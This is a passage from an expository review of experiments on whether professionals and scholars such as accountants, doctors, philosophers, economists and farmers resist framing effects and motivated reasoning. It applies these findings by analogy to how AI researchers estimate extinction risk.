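Judges and agents are not necessarily good with numbers, so wording might have less influence on professionals who are. To test this, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) compared 259 certified public accountants with 648 students in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*. The accountants had an average of 11 years' experience, and their training covers probability and expected value.

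Each participant answered a problem about a disease and a problem about business, one with outcomes described as gains and the other as losses. Nobody saw both versions of the same problem, so nobody could notice that they were equivalent. The instructions also stressed that every number was exact, which rules out reading "200" as "at least 200".

Among students, 30% took the gamble when the outcomes were described as gains and 65% when they were described as losses. For accountants, the rates were 42% and 78%. The accountants gambled more often overall, but the wording had nearly the same effect on both groups, 35 percentage points for students and 36 for accountants.

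Accountants were not protected from framing effects by working in their own field. The effect was slightly smaller on the business problem than on the disease problem, but the same was true of the students. If experience with financial decisions had made accountants less sensitive to wording, the difference between the two problems should have been larger for them than for the students.

The experiment included another pair of choices in which a correct answer was easier to identify. In one, people chose between a certain prize and a gamble with a higher average payoff. About 55% of accountants and 54% of students took the gamble. Any accountant could work out that the gamble was worth more on average, but a person who dislikes risk could still prefer the certain prize.

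The students in this comparison were not typical lay people. Reyna and colleagues gave both groups the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The accountants and students had similar scores, and both did better than nearly all of 35 earlier samples. Among students, the framing effect was 19 points for those who solved none of the puzzles and 44 for those who solved all three. Among accountants, it ranged from 25 to 56 points with no steady trend across scores. If less reflective people in the general public resemble the students who solved none, accountants might look more susceptible to framing than the public.

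Reyna and colleagues take the accountants' results as support for fuzzy-trace theory, because the accountants showed framing effects despite their skill with numbers. But the theory fits both the agents, who were more susceptible than students, and the accountants, who were as susceptible as students, so neither result is a strong test of it. The accountants' results do contradict the expectation that numeracy and professional training remove the effect.

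### Does it help when the problem comes from one's own work?

The disease problem may be a poor test for most professionals, since few of them plan for epidemics. Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports four experiments on 1,337 people in Norway, the first three of which adapted the problem to the participants' jobs. Financial advisers at a trade union chose between pension investments, and leaders in local government and at a hospital chose between layoff plans during the COVID-19 pandemic, which was causing many layoffs. The fourth experiment gave a salary negotiation to a general sample of employees and leaders.

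Wording affected the answers in all four experiments. People rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one). The financial advisers averaged 3.2 when the problem described gains and 3.5 when it described losses, and the local government leaders averaged 4.3 and 4.7. These shifts are less than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with Kühberger's estimate of about 0.6 for the disease problem.

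Mayiwar's experiments don't establish that professionals resist framing when the problem comes from their own work. Each participant answered both versions, one after the other, and some probably noticed that the versions matched and kept their answers consistent. The experiments also had no lay group, so nobody knows whether students given the same problems in the same format would have shown a larger effect.

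In Mayiwar's study, half of the participants chose for themselves and half for a client or colleague, which made little difference to the framing effect. The physicians in the lung-cancer experiment imagined that they were the patient, so they may not have been using their professional judgment. Mayiwar's results suggest that asking them to choose for a patient would not have changed much.

### When do two groups really differ?

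A framing effect can be significant in lay people but not in experts simply because fewer experts were tested. It is a common mistake to conclude from this pattern that expertise protects against framing. Suppose the effect is exactly 15 points in both groups, half of each group reads each version, and answers are near 50%. With 400 lay people, the standard error is about 5 points, so the effect is clearly significant. With 100 experts, the standard error is about 10 points, and the same effect is not significant.

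The right test compares the two effects directly. In this example, the estimated difference between them is 0 with a standard error of about 11 points, so the data are compatible with the experts' effect being more than 20 points smaller or larger. Such comparisons can require much larger samples. Mayiwar calculated that, to detect the observed difference between the framing effect on choices for oneself and on choices for others, the experiment on financial advisers would have needed 698 people instead of 271, and the one on local government leaders would have needed 2,000 instead of 237.

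The largest comparisons of professionals and lay people are also less precise than they look. If the four versions of the Geneva trial went to equal numbers of people, the effect of switching from survival to deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points smaller to 12 points larger among doctors than among patients. By a rough calculation, the effect among the accountants could be anywhere from 8 points smaller to 10 points larger than among the students.

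For accountants, that is enough to reject the idea that experience removes most of a 35-point effect, but not that it removes a fifth. For doctors, the effect is only about 16 points, so experience could have halved it without the researchers noticing. "No significant difference" between professionals and lay people therefore means that any protection from experience is modest or too small for these samples to detect.

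Small samples can also make a difference look larger than it is. An experiment with 36 agents can reach statistical significance only if the observed difference is large, and chance will have inflated some of the differences that reach it. The direction of the result on agents is therefore more trustworthy than its size, but even the direction needs to be replicated with another group of agents.

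### What can professionals learn from experience?

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how firefighters and nurses make good snap judgments, described when experience should lead to skill. The work has to have regular patterns, and people need to learn quickly and clearly whether their judgments were right. Weather forecasters meet both conditions because they make a forecast every day and see the weather soon afterwards. Judges, by contrast, may never learn what became of the offenders they sentence.

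Feedback on outcomes can improve people's estimates without making their choices consistent across wordings. In the disease problem, both programmes save the same number of people on average, so no outcome would show that either choice was a mistake. The mistake is choosing differently when the same options are described another way. People rarely see both descriptions outside an experiment, so an accountant could work for 30 years without getting any feedback on this inconsistency.

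Even where one option is better, experience may be too noisy to reveal it. Suppose a doctor gives the old drug from the Geneva trial to 100 patients and the new one to another 100. On average, six patients will die on the old drug and four on the new one. But there is about a 30% chance that at least as many will die on the new drug as on the old. Doctors learn the drug's benefit from published trials, which present the results in a particular frame.

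Direct experience can weaken framing effects when it is vivid and immediate. Kühberger describes research on equivalent descriptions of a single proportion, such as beef labelled by its percentage of lean or of fat. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product as well as read about it, because someone who has tasted the beef can judge it without the label. A comparable case for a physician might be a treatment whose effects appear within hours, although none of the experiments on physicians used one.

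Professional life may reward people for being swayed by framing. Mayiwar cites research that people trust decision-makers more, and think them better leaders, when they are sensitive to framing. A minister who accepts 400 certain deaths may look callous, while one who guarantees that 200 people will live looks responsible. People whose careers depend on public trust may therefore learn to choose this way. But people who expect to justify their decisions often resist common biases better, so accountability could either strengthen or weaken framing effects.

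### What would this mean for AI researchers?

The table compares the tasks to help apply these findings to AI researchers. It shows whether each task lay in the profession's own field, whether daily work gives quick feedback on such judgments, and whether one answer was better than the other. The feedback entries are rough judgments about the professions, because none of the experimenters measured feedback.

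| Professionals and task | Own field? | Quick feedback? | Was one answer better? | Effect compared with lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians choosing a lung-cancer treatment | For some | Partly | Depends on how people value the early years | No smaller |
| Doctors rating a drug | Yes | Rarely | Yes, the new drug saved more lives | About the same |
| Judges advising on a settlement | Yes | Rarely | Yes, settling was worth more on average | Possibly smaller |
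| Intelligence agents choosing between risks to life | Partly | Rarely | No | Larger |
| Accountants on a business problem | Yes | Partly | No | About the same |
| AI researchers estimating extinction risk | Partly | No | An answer exists, but nobody can check it in time | Unknown from these studies |

No row has a clear "yes" in all of the first three columns, so the experiments don't show how framing effects change under good conditions for learning. A fair test might tell weather forecasters either that there is a 30% chance of rain or that there is a 70% chance of dry weather, then ask them whether to cancel an event.

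AI researchers get quick feedback on much of their work. For example, they can often test within days or weeks whether a change to the training method lowers a model's error rate. They might be less affected by whether they read that a model succeeds on 98% of tasks or fails on 2%. But the Geneva doctors were also reading a familiar kind of figure about their own field, and the wording still affected them.

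A researcher who gives extinction from AI a 5% chance will not find out whether that was too high or too low, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to learn from it. Familiarity with neural networks may help in judging some steps of an argument, such as whether companies can reliably detect a deceptive model, but it gives no way to test the final probability. If experience is useful because of feedback, there is less reason to expect expertise to reduce framing effects in extinction estimates than in doctors' ratings of a drug.

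The starting assumption should therefore be that an equivalence frame affects AI researchers about as much as it affects lay people, though the effect could be modestly smaller or larger. The evidence for a smaller effect comes mainly from judges, who were compared with lay people from other experiments.

None of the studies of professionals tested the kind of emphasis frame that matters most in the AI debate, such as a message about extinction compared with one about lost jobs. The drug trial's relative reduction comes closest, because it leaves out information that the other versions give. Doctors knew that such information existed and could have discounted the claim because it was missing, but they responded at least as strongly as patients. An AI researcher reading a one-sided essay has a better chance of filling the gap, because they may already know the missing counterarguments, whereas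 the doctors could not have known how many patients died in an invented trial.

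## Are scientists and scholars less affected, and does seniority help?

Machine learning researchers produce knowledge and spend much of their time looking for flaws in arguments, so scholars in other fields may be a closer comparison than physicians and accountants, who mostly apply knowledge that others produce. Philosophers respond to an equivalence frame as strongly as other academics do, even when they know the problem well. Senior economists resisted a change of wording that affected PhD students, but this was one experiment with 120 people, and seniority is only one possible explanation. None of these experiments asked about AI, so they apply to AI researchers only by analogy.

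### A discount or a penalty?

Experimental economists should be hard to sway with wording, because framing effects are part of what they study. In *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007) tested them without their knowledge, using registration for a 2006 Economic Science Association meeting at the researchers' own university, Nottingham. Everyone with an accepted paper got an email about registering by 10 July. A random half read that a discounted fee was available until that date, and the rest read that the fee would include a penalty after it. The prices were the same in both emails, at $195 before the deadline and $245 after it for faculty, and $145 and $195 for PhD students.

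| Who registered | Early after reading "discount" | Early after reading "penalty" | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 12 of 18 (67%) | 25 of 27 (93%) | 26 points |
| Faculty | 38 of 43 (88%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | −7 points |

The "penalty" wording made students more likely to register early (p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). It made faculty slightly less likely to do so, though that difference could easily be chance. The effect across the whole sample was only 4 percentage points, so analyzing the two groups together would have shown almost nothing.

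Gächter and colleagues also tested whether the two effects differed, a step many studies of experts skip, and found that they did. By a rough calculation the effects differed by 33 points, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 62. The students' result is also fragile, because p would have been about 0.10 if one of the six students who registered late after reading "discount" had registered on time.

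Faculty also had less room to respond, since 88% of them registered early under the "discount" wording and the "penalty" wording could have raised that rate by at most 12 points. This limit would explain a small increase among faculty, but not a decrease.

### Seniority, income or habit?

"Senior" in this experiment meant only that a person paid the faculty fee. The researchers knew each person's gender and where their institution was, but not their age or income, how many conferences they had attended, or who was paying.

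Income doesn't explain the pattern well. Fifty dollars matters more to a student than to a professor, so students should have been careful about the deadline under either wording, yet a third of those who read "discount" missed it. It also seems doubtful that the faculty ignored the wording because their universities were paying, since people who didn't care about the money would have had little reason to register early, and 85% of the faculty did.

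Habit is a more plausible explanation. A professor who has registered for 30 conferences knows that fees rise after a deadline and probably has a routine for dealing with them. A student may infer from the word "penalty" that the organisers really want people to register early. This is the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie described, and it should fade as people learn what is normal. Registering for conferences also gives quick feedback, because anyone who forgets pays $50 more.

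Knowledge of framing effects is a weaker explanation than habit, since PhD students in experimental economics have probably read about them too. If habit is the reason, senior AI researchers might resist the effects of wording in decisions they make every month, but we can infer little from the experiment about how they would estimate the probability of extinction.

### Do philosophers notice that two descriptions match?

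Experiments have shown that irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, change lay people's judgments about thought experiments. Some philosophers have replied that these results are weak evidence about people with the right training, since much of a philosopher's training consists of working out whether two descriptions differ in any way that matters. They call this the expertise defence.

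In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. The median age in both groups was between 45 and 54. Everyone answered one problem worded as lives saved and another worded as deaths. The two problems were a version of the disease problem with 800 lives at risk and a problem about a nuclear meltdown.

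Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble on the first problem they saw when the options described lives saved, and 79% did when the options described deaths. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. The framing effect was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others. By a rough calculation, the effect on philosophers could be anywhere from 3 points smaller to 17 points larger than the effect on other academics, so training in philosophy could have removed at most a small part of it.

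Knowing about framing did not help either. Among the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects or loss aversion, 26% said they already had a stable opinion on them, and 13% claimed expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no smaller effects in any of these groups. Only about 65 people claimed expertise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction among them.

Half the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 77 seconds on the first problem, compared with 45 for the others, but the wording affected them just as much. Extra time to think does not seem to make people restate the numbers in the other wording.

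### Do specialists do better on their own subject?

Most philosophers don't work on disease control, but the experiment also included the trolley problem, which ethicists know well. Participants rated the morality of diverting a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. They also rated a case in which someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path or dropping the person through a trapdoor.

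People who saw the pushing or dropping case first were more likely to give both cases the same rating. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 56% did so when they saw that case first and 26% when they saw it second, compared with 52% and 42% among other philosophers. The ethicists' shift looks larger, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. The safer conclusion is that specialising in ethics gave no visible protection against the effect of order.

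Expertise might even carry an effect from one judgment to another. After the boxcar cases, participants judged, as a general principle, whether harming someone face to face is morally better or worse than harming them less directly. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had seen the trapdoor called face-to-face harm better, against 22% of those who had seen the push. Someone trained to make principles fit cases may adjust the principle when an irrelevant detail has changed their view of a case. The evidence for this is weak, though. The other academics moved 5 points in the same direction, so the two groups may not differ. The 2012 experiment also found that the order of cases changed philosophers' support for a well-known moral principle, but the 2015 experiment did not reproduce this.

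### How do philosophers compare with everyone else?

The academics in the 2015 study are not typical lay people, so a broader baseline is useful. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In each experiment, people judged a moral scenario worded either positively, as in lives saved, or negatively, as in lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in experiments that gave each wording to different people. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, reduced it to 0.22.

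On the same scale, the effect in the 2015 study was about 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for the other academics, so philosophers don't look resistant by this standard. This doesn't mean that academics are unusually easy to sway, because the disease problem produces larger effects than most scenarios.

The correction for publication bias also matters when a study tests only experts and compares them with published results on lay people. Suppose wording shifts experts' judgments by 0.25 standard deviations. Expertise seems to halve the effect if we compare this with the published average of 0.50, but it seems to make no difference if we compare it with the corrected average. Testing experts and lay people on the same problem in the same experiment is much safer.

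In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on lay people and moral philosophers. The combined effect was larger in lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the disease-style problem had a significant effect on the philosophers by itself.

The best sign of an expert advantage came from a story about a man who can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it towards a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected lay people but not philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage, but a significant effect in one group and not the other does not establish that the two effects differ. In a discussion of the results, one of them also accepted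 that this result would not survive a correction for having tested several scenarios. The two wordings are also not fully equivalent, since one mentions the five swimmers and the other mentions the fisherman. The difference is closer to an emphasis frame, and philosophers may have resisted it because they kept both outcomes in mind.

### Were these fair tests?

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini objects that the experimenters used cases philosophers already know. The trolley problem is new to a lay person, while a philosopher has read and taught about it for years, so the two groups are doing different tasks. Rini also distinguishes between having better intuitions and making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same unsteady first reactions as everyone else but discard the doubtful ones before building a theory on them.

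A reply, *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, argues that this objection rests on empirical premises Rini gives no evidence for. The 2015 experiment is also evidence against part of it. If the problem were fleeting reactions, the philosophers who had time to reflect or who reported stable opinions should have done better, and they didn't. But 15 seconds of enforced reflection is far less than a philosopher gives to a published argument, and people may be wrong about how stable their opinions are.

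Rini's distinction also applies to surveys of AI researchers. An estimate that someone types into a form in half a minute may be easier to shift than one the same person has defended in print.

In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) reviewed the experiments and concluded that expert intuition in philosophy is "largely a myth". Horvath distinguishes two possible benefits of expertise: much better judgments overall and immunity to irrelevant influences. Chess masters clearly have better judgments, yet in one experiment the order of chess problems affected them, though not grandmasters, who are stronger still. Immunity may therefore come only with a very high level of skill, which chess players build from thousands of positions with prompt and reliable feedback. Philosophers get no comparable practice or feedback in judging thought experiments.

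Experts can be worth listening to even if wording sways them as much as it sways everyone else. Horvath describes an experiment in which philosophers differed from lay people in skills such as recognising which details of a case are relevant. Similarly, an AI researcher may understand a survey question about extinction better than a member of the public does, yet be swayed just as much by its wording.

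### Economic policy and farming

Officials who choose between policies have reason to learn not to be swayed by wording, because advocates are always describing the options to them. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) gave students and professionals the disease problem and three economic policy scenarios of the same form. They defined expertise by the qualifications and work experience that governments look for when recruiting officials.

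Wording had a smaller effect on the policy problems than on the disease problem. When the outcomes were gains, most people chose the certain option in all three scenarios. When they were losses, people had no clear preference in two scenarios and leaned towards the gamble in the third. Highly qualified people were about as susceptible as the rest, and wording was the only consistent predictor of choices in a statistical model. On its own, the model's result on qualifications shows that qualified people gambled about as often as others, but not that wording affected them as much.

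Kuehnhanss and colleagues read Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 studies as suggesting that experts may be somewhat less susceptible to framing than students, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that it found no significant difference between groups of participants. Both could be right if experts showed a slightly smaller effect but the difference was not statistically significant.

Emphasis frames are harder to study in experts because people's values affect how they respond. In *Finding the Right Value*, Andrews, Clawson and colleagues (2017) tested professional farmers, who know a great deal about tillage but are not policy specialists. The researchers varied the message about no-till agriculture (planting crops without ploughing) and measured the farmers' interest in the practice. They expected experts to think hard about a message, respond strongly if it matched their values, and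 move the opposite way if it clashed. The effect did depend on how much a farmer valued the environment, especially when the frame was unfamiliar.

*Enlightening Experts* (Andrews, 2015), the dissertation from the same research, reports that frames may have no influence of their own on experts but a substantial influence through the experts' values and past experience. An average can hide this influence. In an invented example, a message about the environment raises interest by 10 points among half of the farmers and lowers it by 10 points among the other half. The framing effect, measured as a difference between averages, is zero, even though the message changed interest in both halves.

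An experiment on AI researchers could go wrong in the same way. A message about extinction might worry researchers who already care about the long-term future and irritate those who think such talk distracts from present harms. If researchers divide over such messages more sharply than the public does, their average opinion would move less than the public's, even if individual researchers moved just as much. The farmer study had no lay group, so it can't show whether experts divide more than other people.

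### Few experiments on natural scientists

Researchers have rarely run framing experiments on physicists, biologists or engineers, the scholars whose training most resembles that of machine learning researchers. The 921 academics outside philosophy in the 2015 study may include some natural scientists, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman report them as one group. The 40-point effect in that group suggests that a research career alone does not remove the effect, but we can't tell from it whether chemists, for example, differ from historians.

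### Which kind of expertise did each study vary?

| Comparison | What varied | Type of frame | Effect in the more expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty and PhD students registering for a conference | Seniority, along with age, income and habit | Equivalence, though "penalty" may carry a hint | Smaller |
| Philosophers and other academics | Field knowledge | Equivalence | About the same |
| Philosophers who did and did not know about framing | Familiarity with the problem | Equivalence | No smaller |
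| Highly qualified people and others on economic policy | Field knowledge and seniority together | Equivalence | About the same |
| Farmers with different values | Values, since all were experts | Emphasis | No lay group |

None of these studies varied numeracy or familiarity with arguments about AI risk. The nearest equivalent to the latter is knowing about framing effects, but a philosopher who recognises the disease problem knows that wording can mislead people, while an AI researcher who has read about extinction risk knows particular reasons for and against worrying.

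### Seniority, age and who stays

Only the conference experiment compared senior researchers with junior ones, and it can't separate the effect of rank from that of age, since professors are usually older than PhD students and trained in a different decade. The philosophy experiment could separate field knowledge from age because its two groups were of similar age, but it did not compare junior philosophers with senior ones. The results for experienced accountants are some evidence that years in a profession don't generally reduce framing effects.

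Seniority can also seem to help even if nobody becomes less susceptible to wording. Suppose a field has 100 PhD students, and wording moves half of them by 40 points and the other half not at all, so the average effect is 20 points. If 40 of the unaffected students and 20 of the affected ones become professors, the average effect among the professors is 13 points. The effect is a third smaller only because more of the unaffected students stayed. Selection would instead make professors look more susceptible if universities promoted people for quick and confident opinions.

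To find out whether experience changes people, researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates and other students for three and a half years, according to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?*. Their data did not fit well with the idea that training in philosophy improves judgments about thought experiments. Because the study looked at undergraduates, it leaves open whether 20 years in a field would make people less easily swayed by wording.

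A cheaper design would compare people of the same age with different amounts of time in a field, such as a 40-year-old professor and a 40-year-old who has just finished a PhD after another career. This would separate the effect of years in the field from that of age, but not from that of selection, because the professor has won a job in a competitive market and the new graduate has not.

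## Does skill with numbers and evidence protect people, or sharpen motivated reasoning?

Comparing accountants with students is a crude way to find out what skill does, because the two groups also differ in age, income and habits. Psychologists can instead give people from one population a maths or reasoning test and check whether high scorers respond less to wording. In these experiments, numeracy weakens the framing effect when the frame is a single percentage but makes little difference on problems like the disease problem. Some researchers also argue that skill makes people better at defending what their side already believes, though a large US test in 2023 found no sign of this. The evidence comes from students, the public and legal professionals, so it applies to AI researchers only by analogy.

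### Percentages and small bets

In 2006 the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues asked people to rate students' work from their exam results. Some read, for example, that Emily got 74% of the exam right, and others that she got 26% wrong. The positive wording led to higher ratings, especially among people who scored low on a numeracy test. Peters and colleagues think numerate people are more likely to convert one percentage into the other, while less numerate people react to how "26% wrong" feels. The researchers also measured general intelligence, but it did not explain the differences between the two groups, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

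Zhu and Feldman repeated the experiment with 860 online workers in the United States and again found a weaker effect among the more numerate. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, judged the replication broadly successful. The difference in framing effect between more and less numerate people accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, with a plausible range from 0% to 2%. Even a share this small can mean useful protection, because if the groups were of equal size, 1% corresponds to a framing effect about 0.4 standard deviations smaller among the more numerate.

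Skill with numbers does not always protect people. Reyna and colleagues describe a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no gain or loss. It is worth $1.75 on average. Changing the other outcome to a 5-cent loss lowers the average to about $1.71, but people rate the bet as more attractive because $9 looks like a lot of money next to 5 cents. Reyna and colleagues note that this mistake is larger among more numerate people, and Zhu and Feldman found the same. Peters attributes it to numerate people paying closer attention to numbers and getting stronger feelings from comparing them, even when the comparison is irrelevant.

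The exam experiment is a better guide to AI risk questions than the disease problem, because a probability of extinction is also a single proportion. Any machine learning researcher could subtract it from one to get the probability of survival, but the Geneva doctors could do the same kind of subtraction, and the wording still affected them.

### Thinking styles and the disease problem

The evidence that skill helps is weaker for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* used a financial version of the disease problem, in which a $600 investment has gone bad. Some people chose between keeping exactly $200 and taking a one-third chance of keeping it all. Others read the same options described as losses. The word "exactly" ruled out reading $200 as a minimum. The gain or loss wording still shifted choices, by 0.50 standard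 deviations among students and 0.34 among online workers.

In the combined sample of 506 people, the correlation with following the frame was 0.02 for the cognitive reflection test, −0.05 for self-rated ease with numbers, and 0.08 for both openness to opposing evidence and "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. A correlation of 0.08 explains less than 1% of the differences in how much people followed the frame. The study did not include a full numeracy test, and people who say they are good with numbers aren't always right.

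Peters and Irwin Levin found in 2008 that less numerate people showed larger framing effects in their choices, but Peters and colleagues found no such difference in 2011 when people judged the risk of a medication. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* argues that a weak relationship would produce this pattern, reaching statistical significance in some samples but not others. It cites Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008), who found that cognitive ability also has only a small effect on many standard biases. Among the accountants and students described earlier, high scores on the reflection test did not protect against framing either.

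What people do with a problem may matter more than their general style of thinking. In a 1994 experiment by Kazuhisa Takemura, the framing effect disappeared when people had to write a justification for their choice. Almashat and colleagues reduced it in 2008 by asking people to list each medical treatment's advantages and disadvantages before choosing. But a 15-second delay and an instruction to consider other descriptions did not help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Writing may help more because people making the case for an option have to mention what the frame leaves out.

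### Why it helps to see both wordings

Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) found that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thought, were as susceptible to framing as everyone else when each person saw only one wording. When each person saw both wordings, those with a high need for cognition were more likely to give consistent answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir concluded that enjoying hard thought helps people notice an inconsistency but doesn't make either wording influence them less.

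Suppose, for example, that changing the wording would change the answers of 40 in every 100 people, whether or not they are reflective. If each person sees one wording, the experimenter finds a 40-point effect in both groups. If each person sees both, some will notice that the problems match and repeat their first answer. If 60% of reflective people notice and 20% of the others do, then 16 in 100 reflective people contradict themselves, compared with 32 in 100 of the others. The reflective group looks half as biased, although the wording affects both groups equally.

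If this explanation is right, the advantage should fade when people forget the first wording before they see the second. A 2002 experiment by Levin and colleagues fits this prediction. The researchers showed people the two wordings a week apart and found no relationship between need for cognition and framing effects.

Outside the laboratory, people usually see a risk described in only one wording. A researcher who reads a survey question about the probability of extinction has no other wording to compare it with, so being good at noticing inconsistency helps little. That skill also helps only with equivalence frames, where both wordings should get the same answer.

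### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who developed the theory of cultural cognition, argues that skill could also make people more biased when they have a stake in the answer. The theory holds that people fit their beliefs about risk to their group's values, which is a kind of motivated reasoning. Kahan's research places people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. In US disputes over environmental and technological risks, hierarchical individualists tend to oppose egalitarian communitarians.

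Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why a sensible person might reason this way. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does that voter no harm. But an opinion that offends friends, neighbours or customers can do the voter a great deal of harm. So each person benefits from believing what their group believes, even though everyone is worse off when a whole society does it.

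Few factual questions provoke this kind of motivated reasoning. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous. A belief first has to become a sign of group membership, so that people know which side holds it and what it would mean to disagree.

Kahan's theory predicts that the gap between political groups on divisive subjects will widen as people's skills improve, because skilled people are better at finding reasons for what their group thinks. A more familiar account, that people disagree about risks because they don't understand the science, predicts that the gap will narrow. Some AI researchers similarly attribute public worry about AI to a lack of understanding.

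In 2012 Kahan and colleagues reported survey results that fitted the second prediction. Americans with opposing cultural values disagreed about climate change, and those who knew the most science and were best with numbers disagreed most. But the survey shows only that skill and disagreement are correlated. People who care a lot about politics might both read more about climate science and hold stronger views on it, in which case skill isn't what divides them.

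### One table, two subjects

To find out whether people use their skill selectively, Kahan and colleagues needed a problem that was hard, had a correct answer, and could be about either a divisive subject or a dull one. They gave 1,111 US adults the results of an imaginary study in a table of four numbers. In one version, the study was about a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
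|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The two groups differ in size, so the reader has to compare shares, and a smaller share got better with the cream. The researchers chose the numbers so that two tempting shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Comparing the cream users who got better with those who got worse (223 against 75) makes the cream look effective, and so does comparing the number of people who got better with and without it (223 against 107).

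In another version, the same four numbers described cities. The top row showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, and the bottom row showed cities that had not. The columns separated cities where crime fell from cities where it rose. Read correctly, the table implies that cities with a ban did worse. The shortcuts suggest they did better, which most liberal Democrats would be happy to believe.

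The researchers also made a second copy of each table with the column headings swapped. In the swapped gun table, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75. A quick reader would conclude that the ban increased crime, but crime rose in only 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one. The correct answer to this table suits liberal Democrats, while the quick answer suits conservative Republicans. Each person saw one of the four tables, chosen at random.

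The arithmetic is identical for the skin cream and the gun law, so any difference in accuracy must come from what people think the numbers are about. This isn't strictly a framing experiment, though, because the two subjects are different.

### How skill affected the answers

Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. Numeracy helped with the skin cream tables, which 75% of people in the top tenth on a nine-question numeracy test interpreted correctly. Only 57% of the same group interpreted the gun tables correctly.

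Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much numeracy helped people with different politics. The figures below show how much more likely someone with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the gun table correctly than someone with three:

| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points (±16) | 3 points (±16) |
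| Liberal Democrats | 32 points (±20) | 11 points (±20) |

Numeracy helped people get the right answer when the data supported their politics, but made little or no clear difference when the data contradicted their politics. The gap in correct answers between these two groups was therefore 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 among more numerate people. On the skin cream problem, Democrats and Republicans did equally well at every level of numeracy.

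Kahan and colleagues explain this in terms of effort. Most people start with the shortcut and, however good they are at maths, stop there if it gives a welcome answer. If the answer is unwelcome, they look harder, and those with enough skill find the mistake. People were not just choosing the answer their party would like, because then less numerate people would have done as well as the most numerate whenever the correct answer was the welcome one.

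The main result is less precise than its fame suggests. The two gaps differ by 20 points, with a margin of 16 points either way, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. The sample also included few of the most skilled people, who matter most for any comparison with AI researchers. The most skilled tenth is about 110 people, or around 14 in each group when divided between the four tables and two political sides.

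### The replications

In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure to reproduce the result. People's politics affected how they read the data, but more numerate people were not more biased. They were also more likely to correct their answers when the experimenters made them consider competing interpretations of the data, which suggests that skill can help when people are prompted to use it.

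Kahan objected that this experiment couldn't test the original finding, and Brandt (2017) set out the reasons in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website. Ballarini and Sloman had 66 students, about one of whom (1%) was conservative. To make up for the small sample, they gave each student several problems. That helps when comparing one problem with another, but it cannot show how conservatives differ from liberals, or numerate people from others, if the sample has hardly anyone from one of the groups.

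*Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reproduces the emails that followed. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word and said that differences between the studies probably explained the null result. Sloman stood by the claim, arguing that they had tested an idea from Kahan's paper and found the opposite pattern. Kahan was right about the statistics, because a study of 66 students cannot rule out an effect that may have been only 4 points. But the same argument applies to the original experiment, whose sample was not large for its claim about the top tenth.

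Other researchers have obtained conflicting results:

- Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, used data about the risks of climate change with an Australian sample and reproduced the original pattern.
- Lind and colleagues used data about refugees and crime in Sweden and found that numeracy reduced the bias.
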